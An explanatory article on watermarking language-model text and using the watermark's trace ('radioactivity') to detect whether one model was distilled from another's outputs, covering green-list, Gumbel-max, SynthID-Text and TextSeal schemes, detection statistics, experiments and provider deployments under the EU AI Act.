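# Watermarks and planted outputs as evidence that one AI model was trained on another's text

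## What is distillation, and how is a text watermark made and read?

Distillation means training one language model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Developers often distil their own large models to get small ones that cost less to run. The practice becomes contentious when a company buys access to a competitor's model, sends it many prompts and trains its own model on the answers.

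The teacher's owner can see the queries that reach its servers, but not what customers do with the answers. If a rival later releases a model that answers in much the same way, the rival may have distilled the teacher, or both companies may have trained on much the same books and web pages. To tell these apart, the owner needs its outputs to contain something that the rival's model is very unlikely to have learned from any other source.

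One candidate is a watermark, which here means a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that only the holder of a secret key can read. Companies developed text watermarks mainly to recognise AI-written passages. But in *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that a student trained on watermarked text inherits a detectable trace of the watermark, a property researchers call radioactivity. How that trace forms depends on how the watermark was put into the text.

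### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and scaling the results so they add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

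Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), an explainer from the company that makes the Claude models, uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" and will almost certainly not be "sugary". If the model gives "overcast" a 60% probability and "grey" 40%, a random number decides between them, and most readers would not care which word was chosen. A long answer contains many such choices. Customers who use a model through its programming interface can often adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, leaving no randomness.

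During training, the developer shows the model existing text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on a chosen set of texts. A company that distils a rival's model through a paid interface typically fine-tunes its own model, the student, on answers from the rival's model, the teacher. This makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's token at each position. The company usually sees only those tokens and not the teacher's full table of probabilities, so any mark meant to pass from teacher to student has to be in the choice of tokens.

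### Three ways to mark text

The best-known watermarks all use a pseudorandom function. Before each token is generated, the software gives the function a secret number (the key) and the few tokens that came just before (the watermark window). The same key and window always give the same output, but the output looks random to anyone without the key. The schemes differ in how they use this output.

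The green-list scheme uses the output to split the vocabulary into a green list, with, say, a quarter of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token and then samples as usual. The split changes with each window, so a word may be green after one phrase and red after the next, and no word becomes conspicuously common. A bonus of 1 multiplies each green token's weight in the softmax by e, or about 2.7. When many tokens are about equally likely, this raises the chance of a green one from 25% to roughly 48%, but when a single red token already has 99% of the probability, the chance rises only from 1% to 2.7%.

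Gumbel-max does not change the model's scores. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, devised it at OpenAI in 2022. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he calls it the first proposal for watermarking a language model that he knows of. The pseudorandom function assigns each candidate token a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. For example, if "overcast" (p = 0.6) gets R = 0.5 and "grey" (p = 0.4) gets R = 0.8, then 0.5^(1/0.6) is about 0.32 and 0.8^(1/0.4) is about 0.57, so the software picks "grey". If the model had given "overcast" a probability of 0.98, the same values of R would have produced "overcast" by a wide margin.

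The rule chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. If R is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln R behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at a rate of one per unit of time, and (−ln R)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. The token with the largest R^(1/p) has the smallest (−ln R)/p, so its event comes first. The chance that a given event comes first is its share of the total rate, which is p because the probabilities add up to one.

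With one key, Gumbel-max gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Sander and colleagues point out that a phrase which recurs within an answer can also make the model repeat itself in a loop. Their scheme, TextSeal, switches at random between two keys to restore some variation.

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, developed at Google DeepMind, keeps some real randomness by running a knockout tournament. The software first draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, for instance eight, with repeats allowed. Perhaps five of them are "overcast" and three are "grey". The candidates meet in pairs. In each pair the token with the higher pseudorandom value goes through, and a coin toss breaks ties. The values are fresh for each round and depend on the key, the window and the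 token. Eight candidates become four, then two, then one, and that last token goes into the text. "Overcast" is likelier to win because it has more entries, but a run of high values can carry "grey" through. (In practice the software can calculate the effect of a much deeper tournament without drawing every candidate.)

Sander and colleagues divide watermarks according to whether they distort the model's probabilities. The green-list scheme distorts them by making some tokens likelier, and a large bonus can degrade the writing. Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text only replace the source of randomness. In SynthID-Text's tournament, every candidate is drawn from the model's own probabilities, and the pseudorandom values aren't biased toward any token. Across all possible keys, each token therefore wins exactly as often as it would have been chosen without the watermark. Google also tested SynthID-Text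 on some Gemini traffic and, according to Anthropic, found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

This guarantee covers one token at a time. It fails for the answer as a whole if the same window occurs twice, because the pseudorandom values then repeat. The usual remedy is to mark only the first occurrence. The guarantee also holds only on average over keys. Under any one key, the scheme consistently favors certain tokens after a given window. A scheme can therefore preserve quality and still leave the pattern that a detector needs.

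### Reading the mark

To check a passage, the detector recomputes the pseudorandom values from the key and the passage's tokens, then tests whether the tokens agree with the key more often than expected by chance. It needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities, and Aaronson describes working without them as the main technical problem his scheme solved.

The green list gives the simplest arithmetic. Take a passage of 100 tokens and a green list that holds a quarter of the vocabulary. Text written without the key should contain about 25 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. Suppose the detector counts 46. If each token has an independent one-in-four chance of being green, the probability of 46 or more is

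P(X ≥ 46) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100−k), summed from k = 46 to 100, ≈ 4.3 × 10^−6,

or about 1 in 235,000. The common shortcut of treating the count as a bell curve gives about 6 × 10^−7, which is seven times too small. Approximations that work well near the average can go badly wrong this far out.

The figure of 1 in 235,000 is a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the text had no contact with the mark. The chance that the text is unmarked is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common marked text was to begin with.

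The person running the detector sets a threshold in advance. Suppose they flag any 100-token passage with 36 or more green tokens. An unmarked passage would reach that threshold by chance 0.9% of the time. This is the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked passages that the test flags. Power is the share of marked passages that it flags. If each token in marked text has a 46% chance of being green, the power is about 98%. Raising the threshold to 46 would cut false positives to 1 in 235,000, but it would also cut the power to about 54%. When the test is applied to models instead of passages, the false-positive rate is the share of undistilled models flagged, and power is the share of distilled models flagged.

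Length and predictability both change these numbers. Suppose the mark is weaker, so that only 35% of the tokens in marked text are green. At the threshold of 36, the test catches about 45% of marked passages. With 400 tokens instead of 100, and a threshold that still keeps false positives below 1%, it catches about 97%.

For Gumbel-max, the detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the tokens in the text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and its total follows a gamma distribution, so the p-value is again exact. Marked text scores higher because the selection rule favours tokens with a large R. Sander and colleagues prove that the expected excess grows with the entropy of the text, a measure of how uncertain the model was at each step. Over 100 tokens, unmarked text averages a total of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Marked text would total about 150 if every token were an even choice between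 two, but only about 105 if the model were 99% sure of each token, which is too small a difference to distinguish from noise. A SynthID-Text detector similarly checks whether the chosen tokens have higher tournament values than expected by chance.

This is why predictable text carries such a weak watermark under any of these schemes. In Anthropic's example, which names Isaac Newton's most famous work, the only correct word after *Principia* is "Mathematica". If all eight candidates in a tournament are "Mathematica", the key cannot affect which word is chosen. A large enough bonus in the green-list scheme could force a different word, but the text would then be wrong.

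### Which providers mark their text

Text watermarks were a research topic for several years before most large providers adopted them. Aaronson writes that a colleague at OpenAI, Hendrik Kirchner, implemented and tested his scheme, but the company's leaders decided against using it, mostly because they worried that customers would leave for a model without a watermark. According to Aaronson, Google did deploy its watermark, SynthID, in all its Gemini text models, but tightly restricted who could run the detector. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has also released an open-source version of the text watermark.

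Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content identifiable by machine, starting on 2 August 2026 for newly launched models. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that models already on the market had until 2 December. A Code of Practice from the European Commission lists measures that a provider can take. Signing it is voluntary, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that compliance with the code creates a presumption of compliance with the law. Every major provider that signed has the same reason to mark its text, so providers have less reason than before to fear losing customers to a competitor that leaves its text unmarked.

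On 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text. It said it was doing this to comply with the Act, and that it would mark text worldwide because it had no durable way to confine the watermark to one region. The mark contains no information about the user. Anthropic acknowledged that detection works poorly on short samples, and that the mark is sparser in factual passages and in text that Claude has only proofread, where nearly all the words are the human author's. Code generally carries less of the mark than other writing, because replacing one term with another often breaks a program.

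Code leaves less room for a watermark than prose does, but how much less is debatable. Aaronson, answering a reader's question, said that most code should have plenty of entropy, since a programmer can choose variable names and spacing freely and can often write the same step in several ways. Both views can be right if code carries a weaker watermark per token but comes in large quantities. This matters for distillation because code is likely to be a good part of what a rival would want from a stronger model.

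Anthropic has since extended the watermark to older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists support for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including for text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The mark may be unreliable for six of the older models when a customer changes the temperature or related sampling settings. The detector is in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, independent researchers and some others.

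OpenAI reversed its earlier decision in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026. Its method, textGrain, also puts a statistical signal into word choice. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports the company's test results at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The detector caught roughly 80% of marked psychology passages at 200 tokens and roughly 95% at 400. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower, as expected for text that leaves little room for word choice. On 2 December the French developer Mistral published a variant of Gumbel-max that draws on several sets of keys. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That false-positive rate is stricter than OpenAI's, but the two companies tested on different texts, so their figures can't be used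 to rank the methods.

Where the watermark is switched on may matter more to a company worried about distillation than these detection rates. Anthropic marks the output of supported models wherever customers use them, including the API, which someone would use to collect training data in bulk. Rijo reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, but that its API leaves the watermark off unless the customer enables it. A customer who intends to train a competing model has no reason to enable the watermark.

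## How does a watermark pass into a model trained on marked text?

A student model learns to choose tokens as its teacher did, so if a watermark shifted the teacher's choices, the student picks up some of that shift. Neither company has to intend this, and the student doesn't need the watermark's key.

### From marked images to marked text

The idea began with image classifiers. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out whether someone had trained a classifier on a particular collection of images. The name comes from the radioactive markers used in medicine. An ordinary image watermark would not have worked, because a classifier learns to connect images with labels such as "dog" and ignores any pattern that doesn't help it do so.

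Sablayrolles and colleagues gave each label in an image dataset its own faint pattern. They picked a random direction for each label in the space of features that a classifier computes from an image, then changed the pixels of that label's images, too slightly for the eye to notice, so that the features shifted in that direction. Training a classifier on these images shifts its weights for "dog" towards the "dog" direction. For any other classifier, the direction is a random vector. The distribution of the angle between a fixed vector and a random one is known exactly, so the angle gives a p-value. With access to the weights, they got p-values below 10^−4 when 1% of the training images were marked. They also distilled a marked classifier into a second network and detected the mark there, with p-values below 10^−3, when 2% of the original images were marked.

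A watermark passes more easily into a model when the training data is text. A language model learns to predict the next token, and a text watermark is carried by the choice of tokens, so the watermark is part of what the student model is trained to predict.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, deliberately trained student models to produce watermarked text. One aim was an open model that watermarks its text even when users run it with ordinary sampling software. In the experiment closest to distillation through a paid interface, one copy of Llama 2 7B (a Meta model with 7 billion parameters) generated 640,000 watermarked samples of 256 tokens each, and the researchers fine-tuned another copy on them. The student then wrote 200-token passages without watermarking software.

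With a green-list watermark and a one-token window, the median p-value of these passages was 8 × 10^−7, against 0.5 for unmarked text. With a two-token window, it rose to 0.1. For the Gumbel-max watermark, the median rose from 3 × 10^−17 with a two-token window to 0.3 with a four-token window. The teacher's own passages gave p-values below 10^−15 in all of these settings, so the longer windows had made the watermark harder to learn without weakening the watermark itself.

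All the training text in that experiment was watermarked, and the people training the student wanted it to learn the watermark. A rival would mix the teacher's answers with other data and would have no interest in the watermark. Two years before TextSeal, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues asked whether a trace of the watermark would remain under those conditions, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024).

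### Why the trace is weak in ordinary output

The simplest test is to run the watermark detector on text the suspect model has written. This works poorly because the key produces a separate, unrelated green list for every watermark window, so the model has no general rule to learn. It can only learn that one token is more likely after certain others, and only where the marked training text contained that combination.

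In the earlier example, "The weather today was cold and", a two-token window makes the green list depend on "cold and". Suppose "grey" is on the list and "overcast" is not. A bonus of 3 raises the teacher's probability of writing "grey" from 40% to about 93%. A student trained on many such reports will tend to write "grey" after "cold and". If the reports never contained "damp and", the student has not learned which words the key puts on the green list after that phrase, so whatever it writes there is noise to the detector.

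Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text leave a trace in the same way. They preserve the teacher's probabilities only on average over keys. A provider may use a single key for all its text, and the student then learns which word that key makes more likely after "cold and".

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token windows, and a training set of 14 million tokens can contain at most 14 million of them, or 1.4%. Real writing reuses a small fraction of the possible windows, so new text overlaps with the training text far more than this figure suggests. Even so, many windows in an ordinary answer will not have appeared in the marked text the student was trained on, so a useful test has to concentrate on the ones that did.

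### Two definitions and four kinds of access

Sander and colleagues define radioactivity in terms of a statistical test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that must hold if the suspect is innocent. For a green list with a quarter of the vocabulary, the null hypothesis is that each scored token has an independent one-in-four chance of being green. They then give two definitions:

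- A dataset is α-radioactive if the test can reject the null hypothesis with a p-value below α, where the null hypothesis must hold for any suspect that did not train on that dataset.
- A model is α-radioactive if the test can do the same, where the null hypothesis must hold for any suspect that did not train on that model's outputs.

A smaller α means stronger radioactivity. Because the definitions refer to a particular test, the same text can be strongly radioactive under one test and undetectable under another. The first definition lets a company claim that a rival trained on a specific set of transcripts, whereas the second lets it claim only that the rival trained on something its model wrote, without needing to know what.

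The test a verifier can run depends on its access to the suspect model and to the training data. An open-weight test requires running the model and reading its token probabilities, while a black-box test uses only the text the model returns. The test is supervised if the verifier has the outputs that the suspect model may have trained on, for example because the rival used an account that the teacher's owner can identify. It is unsupervised if the verifier doesn't have those outputs because the rival concealed its identity by using other customers' accounts, which Sander and colleagues consider the most realistic case.

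| | Open-weight test | Black-box test |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervised** | Feed the logged outputs to the suspect and score its predictions | Send the logged prompts to the suspect and score its answers, but only after windows found in the logs |
| **Unsupervised** | Feed new marked text of a similar kind to the suspect and score its predictions | Send new prompts of a similar kind and score the answers, but only after windows found in new marked text |

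Without a watermark, the verifier could still try membership inference, which checks whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to the teacher's logged outputs than to new outputs from the same teacher. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, this required both the suspect's weights and the logs, and it worked only when the suspect had trained on more than about 2% of the logged text.

### Reading mode

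For tests of open-weight models, Sander and colleagues devised a method they call reading mode. The verifier runs the teacher model's text through the suspect model and records what the suspect would have written next at each point, instead of having it generate text.

1. The verifier takes text that the teacher wrote with the watermark on.
2. It runs this text through the suspect. At each position, the suspect computes probabilities for the next token from the teacher's tokens so far, and the verifier notes the most likely one.
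3. The verifier feeds the key and the last few of the teacher's tokens into the pseudorandom function, which returns the green list for that position.
4. It checks whether the suspect's prediction is green. It does not score the token the teacher actually wrote there, which will often be green even if the suspect is innocent.
5. It counts the green predictions and computes a p-value from the binomial formula, leaving out repeated windows so that the suspect gets no credit for copying from earlier in the same text.

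In the weather example, the verifier feeds the suspect the teacher's sentence up to "cold and". If the suspect's most likely next token is "grey", that counts as one green prediction. For a Gumbel-max watermark, the verifier instead looks up the number R that the key assigns to "grey" and adds −ln(1 − R) to the total.

Reading mode tests the suspect model in the contexts where it could have learned the watermark. It is also faster than having the model generate text, because a model can process a whole passage in one pass but generates new text one token at a time. Sander and colleagues ran a million tokens through a suspect model in about two hours on a single graphics processor.

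Even a slight bias is detectable over this many predictions. Suppose the suspect model predicts a green token 26% of the time instead of 25%. In a 100-token passage, that is one extra green token, which is well within chance variation. Over 225,000 predictions, the number in the main open-weight test, it is 58,500 green tokens where chance would give about 56,250. The standard deviation is about 205, so the excess is about 11 standard deviations and the p-value is around 10^−27.

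### The filter for black-box tests

If the suspect model is available only through a chat interface or an API, the verifier can't make it predict the next token at every position in someone else's text. The verifier has to send prompts and score the responses, and many of the token windows in those responses will provide no evidence.

Sander and colleagues deal with this with a filter, a list of watermark windows. The verifier scores a token only if the tokens just before it form a window on the list. In a supervised test, the list contains every window in the logged outputs. In an unsupervised test, the verifier has the teacher generate new marked text and lists the windows in it, assuming that the teacher's common phrases will also be common in whatever the rival collected.

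In a supervised test with 1% of the training text marked, filtering improved the p-value after 75,000 scored tokens from about 10^−8 to about 10^−12. In a separate comparison with 10% of the training text marked and ten runs on different prompts, the supervised filter improved the average p-value only from 10^−4.7 to 10^−5.5. But in the least favourable run, it improved the p-value from 10^−1.9 (about 1 in 80) to 10^−3.7 (about 1 in 5,000). This larger gain matters more than the average one, because a verifier who runs the test once can't know in advance how favourable the run will be.

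Even with the filter, the black-box test is weaker than reading mode, which uses the model's weights. With 10% of the training text marked and no logs, the black-box test reached a p-value of about 10^−3 after 250,000 tokens, while reading mode reached about 10^−12.

### The experiment on Llama models

The teacher in the main experiment was Llama-2-chat-7B. The researchers gave it an instruction and three examples and asked it to write 20 more pairs of instructions and answers. They repeated this until they had 100,000 pairs, or about 14 million tokens. They did this with and without a green-list watermark, which had a two-token window, a green list of a quarter of the vocabulary and a bonus of 3. They then mixed marked and unmarked pairs into six training sets of equal size, in which the marked fraction (the share of the text that carries the watermark) ranged from zero to 100%.

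The student was Llama-1-7B, an earlier Meta model. Sander and colleagues chose it because its original training data differed from the teacher's. If both models had started from the same base, a similarity between them could have come from that base. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the student on each training set, going through the data three times.

The watermark barely affected the students' performance. Their average score across four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming was 15.8 with no marked text and 15.7 with only marked text. A rival would therefore be unlikely to notice the watermark from its own model's scores.

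Reading mode found the mark with a p-value below 10^−5 when 5% of the training text was marked, even though the verifier had none of that text. The evidence was stronger when the verifier had logs that included some of the training text. The researchers kept the marked fraction at 5% and varied how much of the logged text the student had trained on. When the student had trained on 0.1% of it, the p-value was about 10^−5.8. The p-value fell to 10^−6.5 at 1%, 10^−16 at 5%, and below 10^−30 at 10%. A company that can narrow its logs to a few suspicious accounts can therefore get much stronger evidence, even if the rival threw away most of what those accounts collected.

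The teacher's size made little difference. When all the training text was marked, the p-values were between 10^−31 and 10^−33 for teachers of 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters.

### What strengthens the trace

The length of the watermark window had a very large effect. Sander and colleagues measured this by having Llama-2-7B write watermarked continuations of the openings of English Wikipedia articles. They then trained Llama-1-7B on only this watermarked text and ran a black-box test on 30,000 tokens.

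| Watermark window | Green list | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10^−43.7 | 10^−47.2 |
| 2 tokens | 10^−10.2 | 10^−18.4 |
| 4 tokens | 10^−1.4 | 10^−2.8 |

But the watermark was about equally easy to detect in the training text itself at all three lengths, with average p-values between 10^−6 and 10^−9 for a 100-token passage. A provider's watermark could therefore work well for recognising AI-written text but leave almost no trace in a model trained on that text.

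This is because a short window recurs more often in the training text, which gives the student more training on each preference. There are also far fewer short windows, so a larger share of those in the test will have appeared in the student's training text. But providers can't just choose the shortest window, because short windows tend to make the teacher's text repetitive, as Gu and colleagues point out.

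How the rival trains also matters. The next table shows reading-mode results from 10,000 predictions, where again all the training text is marked and the verifier has none of it. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Q-LoRA, which needs less memory than full training, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

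| Training of the student | Average p-value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate 10^−5, full training | 10^−32.4 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10^−5 | 10^−49.6 |
| Learning rate 10^−4 | 10^−58.0 |
| 1 epoch | 10^−20.8 |
| 2 epochs | 10^−29.2 |
| 4 epochs | 10^−34.8 |
| Q-LoRA adapter | 10^−11.0 |
| Student with 13 billion parameters | 10^−33.2 |

The more closely the student fits the teacher's text, the stronger the trace. This is a problem for a rival, since the purpose of distillation is to fit the teacher's text. The exact figures are less reliable than this pattern. To save computation, Sander and colleagues trained only one student for each setting and tested it on different pieces of text, so the results don't show how much the trace varies between training runs.

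The rest of the training data also affects the strength of the trace. With 10% of the text marked, the p-value was about 10^−15 when the other 90% was unmarked AI-written text, but about 10^−32 when humans had written it. Sander and colleagues suspect that the human text shared fewer windows with the marked text. If so, the unmarked AI text weakened the trace because it more often contained the same windows followed by tokens that the key had not influenced.

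### Other languages, and combining tests

A verifier who doesn't know what the rival collected may test on the wrong kind of text. Sander and colleagues trained a student on marked English text only, then prompted it with the openings of Wikipedia articles in five languages and scored 250,000 tokens in each. The p-value was below 10^−50 in English, but 10^−7.8 in French, 10^−5.7 in Spanish, 10^−4.0 in German and 10^−2.1 in Catalan. Text in another language shares few windows with the English training text, so most of what the verifier scores is noise.

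The verifier can test many kinds of text and combine the results with Fisher's method, which Sablayrolles and colleagues had already used to combine the results for different image labels. If the suspect is innocent, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The quantity −ln p then behaves like a waiting time with an average of 1, and the sum

−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ

follows a gamma distribution, just as the Gumbel-max score does for unmarked text. The combined p-value is the chance of a sum at least as large as the one observed.

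For all five languages, the combined p-value is below 10^−50. Applying the formula to the four weaker results alone gives about 4 × 10^−16, so a verifier who hadn't tested in English would still have a strong result. The method assumes that the tests are independent, so the verifier must not count the same combination of window and token in two of them. It also supports only the broader accusation that the rival trained on something the teacher wrote, without establishing which texts the rival used.

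### TextSeal and reasoning traces

The Llama experiment used short answers from models now several generations old. Much of today's distillation uses reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. In the TextSeal paper of May 2026, Sander and colleagues tested whether a watermark also passes into a model trained on these traces.

The teacher was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers selected 5,000 mathematics problems that the student couldn't solve. The teacher worked through them once with each of three watermarks (Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text) and once with no watermark. Each watermark had a three-token window. As a rival might, the researchers discarded traces that were unfinished or repetitive, lacked a clearly marked final answer, or reached the wrong answer. They then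 trained a separate student on each filtered set for three epochs, using adapters.

They tested the students in reading mode on the traces the students had trained on, and scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens for each watermark. The accuracy figures below come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which the student scored 64.5% before training.

| Watermark on the teacher | Traces kept | P-value for the student | Student's accuracy |
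|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 10^−24.8 | 78.8% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 10^−35.8 | 79.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 10^−13.5 | 75.2% |
| None | 2,400 | – | 75.5% |

All three watermarks passed to the student, and none made the traces noticeably less useful for training. *Watermark Basins* (2026) distilled the same teacher into the same student model with TextSeal on. It averaged results over 100 students and also found that marked traces were as useful for training as clean ones.

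The table compares students trained on different amounts of text, which favors TextSeal over Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max's lack of randomness made the teacher fall into repetitive loops more often, so fewer of its traces survived and those that did were shorter. When Sander and colleagues gave every student the same amount of text, Gumbel-max left the strongest watermark signal. This makes sense because Gumbel-max uses one key throughout, while TextSeal used its second key for a tenth of the tokens and so taught the student a less consistent pattern.

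The TextSeal score also gave more weight to positions where the student was uncertain about the next token, since a watermark has the most influence there. In a separate comparison of scoring rules, this weighting lowered TextSeal's p-value from 2.1 × 10^−84 to 3.7 × 10^−110. Both values are far smaller than the 10^−35.8 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Any of these values would be overwhelming evidence if the test's assumptions hold, but the difference is a good reason not to read much into the exact exponent.

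The SynthID-Text result is the most relevant to current products, because Google and Anthropic both use versions of that watermark. It was the weakest of the three results, but its p-value was still 10^−13.5, or about 1 in 30 trillion. However, the conditions favoured the verifier, which had the student's weights and the exact training traces, all of which carried the mark.

A mark can pass even to a student that never trains on the teacher's text. Some developers have a strong model grade a student's answers and then train the student to earn higher grades. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that the grades alone can carry a mark, which then appears in both the form of the student's answers and its problem-solving strategies. A developer that used a competitor's model only as a grader could therefore pick up a detectable mark, provided the competitor had built it into the grades.

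## Can the mark be found by questioning a model whose weights are closed?

Reading mode requires a copy of the suspect model, but a company that distils a rival's product may sell access to the result without releasing the weights. The verifier can then only send prompts and study the answers, as any customer can. The black-box test that Sander and colleagues published in 2024 counts how often those answers contain tokens the key favours. In October 2026, Hongyan Chang, Hady Elsahar and colleagues at Meta reported in *Watermark Basins* that token counting misses most distilled models at strict thresholds, and proposed a test that compares texts by their effect on a third model.

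### Why counting favoured tokens is fragile

Token counting can detect the mark only in tokens that follow a window from the student's marked training text. The filter described earlier discards all other windows, but it can't make the suspect model produce the useful ones. How often those windows recur depends partly on the teacher's style. In *Watermark Basins*, students of Llama-3.1-8B repeated 92% of their two-word windows, and token counting detected 93% of these students at a 5% false-positive rate. Students of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, repeated only 65% of their windows, and the test detected 18% of the students. Longer windows recur less often, which makes the mark harder to detect.

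The teacher's temperature matters too. Temperature is the number by which the software divides every token's score before applying the softmax formula. At 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to one. If "overcast" has a probability of 90% and "grey" 10%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 98.8% and 1.2%.

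A lower temperature leaves less room for the watermark. Over 100 such choices, Gumbel-max text would score about 126 on average at temperature 1 but about 106 at temperature 0.5, while unmarked text averages 100. The student therefore has a weaker pattern to learn. With a one-token window, token counting detected 26% of students at a 0.1% false-positive rate when the teacher's temperature was 1, and 2% when it was 0.5. A rival can lower the temperature without knowing the text is watermarked.

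Asking the suspect model more questions doesn't solve this. To keep the p-value valid, the verifier counts each combination of window and token only once. Common combinations, which the student had the most chances to learn, tend to appear early. Later text mostly adds rare ones, which contribute more noise than evidence. In *Watermark Basins*, the statistical power of token counting peaked within roughly the first half-million tokens and then declined.

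### A faint direction in the weights

The Meta researchers wanted a signal that doesn't depend on exact phrases, so they first looked at how a watermark affects a student's weights. They trained two copies of the same base model on the same teacher's answers to the same prompts, with the answers watermarked for only one copy. They then measured how training had changed each copy's weights.

Each change is a long list of numbers, one per weight, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Call the marked student's change *t* and the clean student's change *c*. The clean student's change gives the task direction, the way the weights move when the model learns mathematics from this teacher. The researchers removed the part of *t* that points along *c*:

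w = t − [(t · c) / (c · c)] c

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a toy model with two weights, if *c* is (10, 0) and *t* is (10, 1), then *w* is (0, 1). Both students moved 10 units in the task direction, and the marked one also moved one unit in another direction.

The researchers then shifted the marked student's weights along each direction and ran reading mode at every point. A small step along *w*, the direction associated with the key, erased the mark, but it remained detectable after much larger steps along *c*, the task direction. The researchers call the region where the mark survives a watermark basin.

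This map comes from one student and one key. Two students trained on different samples of unmarked text would also have slightly different weights, so *w* probably contains some ordinary variation as well as the watermark. But moving along *w* erased the mark, so at least part of *w* matters for detection.

### How the basin test works

A black-box verifier can't measure *w*, because it doesn't have the student's weights. The basin test instead measures how the suspect's text would change the weights of a probe, a model the verifier does have. The default probe is Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model.

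1. The verifier briefly trains the probe on about 450 unmarked answers from the teacher, using an adapter, and then freezes it.
2. The teacher answers 512 prompts under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys, which its owner has never used in production.
3. The verifier sends the suspect 1,900 different prompts on the same subject and keeps the first 512 tokens of each answer, or about a million tokens in all.
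4. For each answer, the verifier computes a gradient. This is the list of small changes to the probe's adapter that would most efficiently make the probe more likely to write that answer. Averaging the gradients gives one arrow for the suspect and one for each key. A fixed random projection shortens each arrow to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between them.
5. The verifier removes the directions that ordinary models share. To find them, it computes gradients for text from 43 public models that never trained on the marked text. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of arrows varies most, and removes the top 100 from every arrow.
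6. It measures the angle between the suspect's arrow and each key's arrow. The score is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The p-value comes from the real key's rank:

p = (1 + number of decoy keys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

If the real key scores highest of the 1,000 keys, the p-value is 0.001. If nine decoys score higher, it is 0.01. A suspect model that wasn't trained on the teacher's text is no more likely to resemble the real key than any given decoy, because the verifier draws all the keys in the same way and treats them identically. The test can't give a p-value below 0.001 without more decoys, and each added decoy requires more teacher text.

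Step 5 is needed because any two sets of mathematics answers have a lot in common. Without it, the suspect's arrow looks similar to every key's arrow, which makes the small differences between keys hard to see. Across all students in the main experiment, removing these directions raised the share caught from 70% to 92%, with a one-token window and a 5% false-positive rate.

The test can probably detect evidence that token counting misses. A language model uses the same weights in many similar contexts, so a student that learned to write "grey" after "cold and" may also become slightly more likely to write it after "damp and". Token counting treats the second case as noise, but the gradient can reflect its resemblance to the teacher's text.

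The verifier doesn't need to know which model the rival started from. With a three-token window and a 0.1% false-positive rate, probes from the Qwen2.5 family detected 69–89% of a set of Qwen students, and Llama 3 probes detected 67–72%. The weakest probe, SmolLM2-1.7B, detected 34%, compared with 3% for token counting.

### Results across 1,200 students

In the main experiment, the researchers distilled one teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, into 24 student architectures with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters. Some of these are versions of the same model, such as one before and one after instruction training. For each window length, they trained 50 students per architecture, or 1,200 students, on mathematics traces marked with TextSeal. The table gives the percentage of students that each test detected.

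| Window | False-positive rate | Basin test | Token counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 5% | 92 | 71 |
| 1 token | 1% | 86 | 52 |
| 1 token | 0.1% | 79 | 29 |
| 2 tokens | 0.1% | 66 | 12 |
| 3 tokens | 5% | 80 | 20 |
| 3 tokens | 1% | 65 | 7 |
| 3 tokens | 0.1% | 45 | 1.3 |

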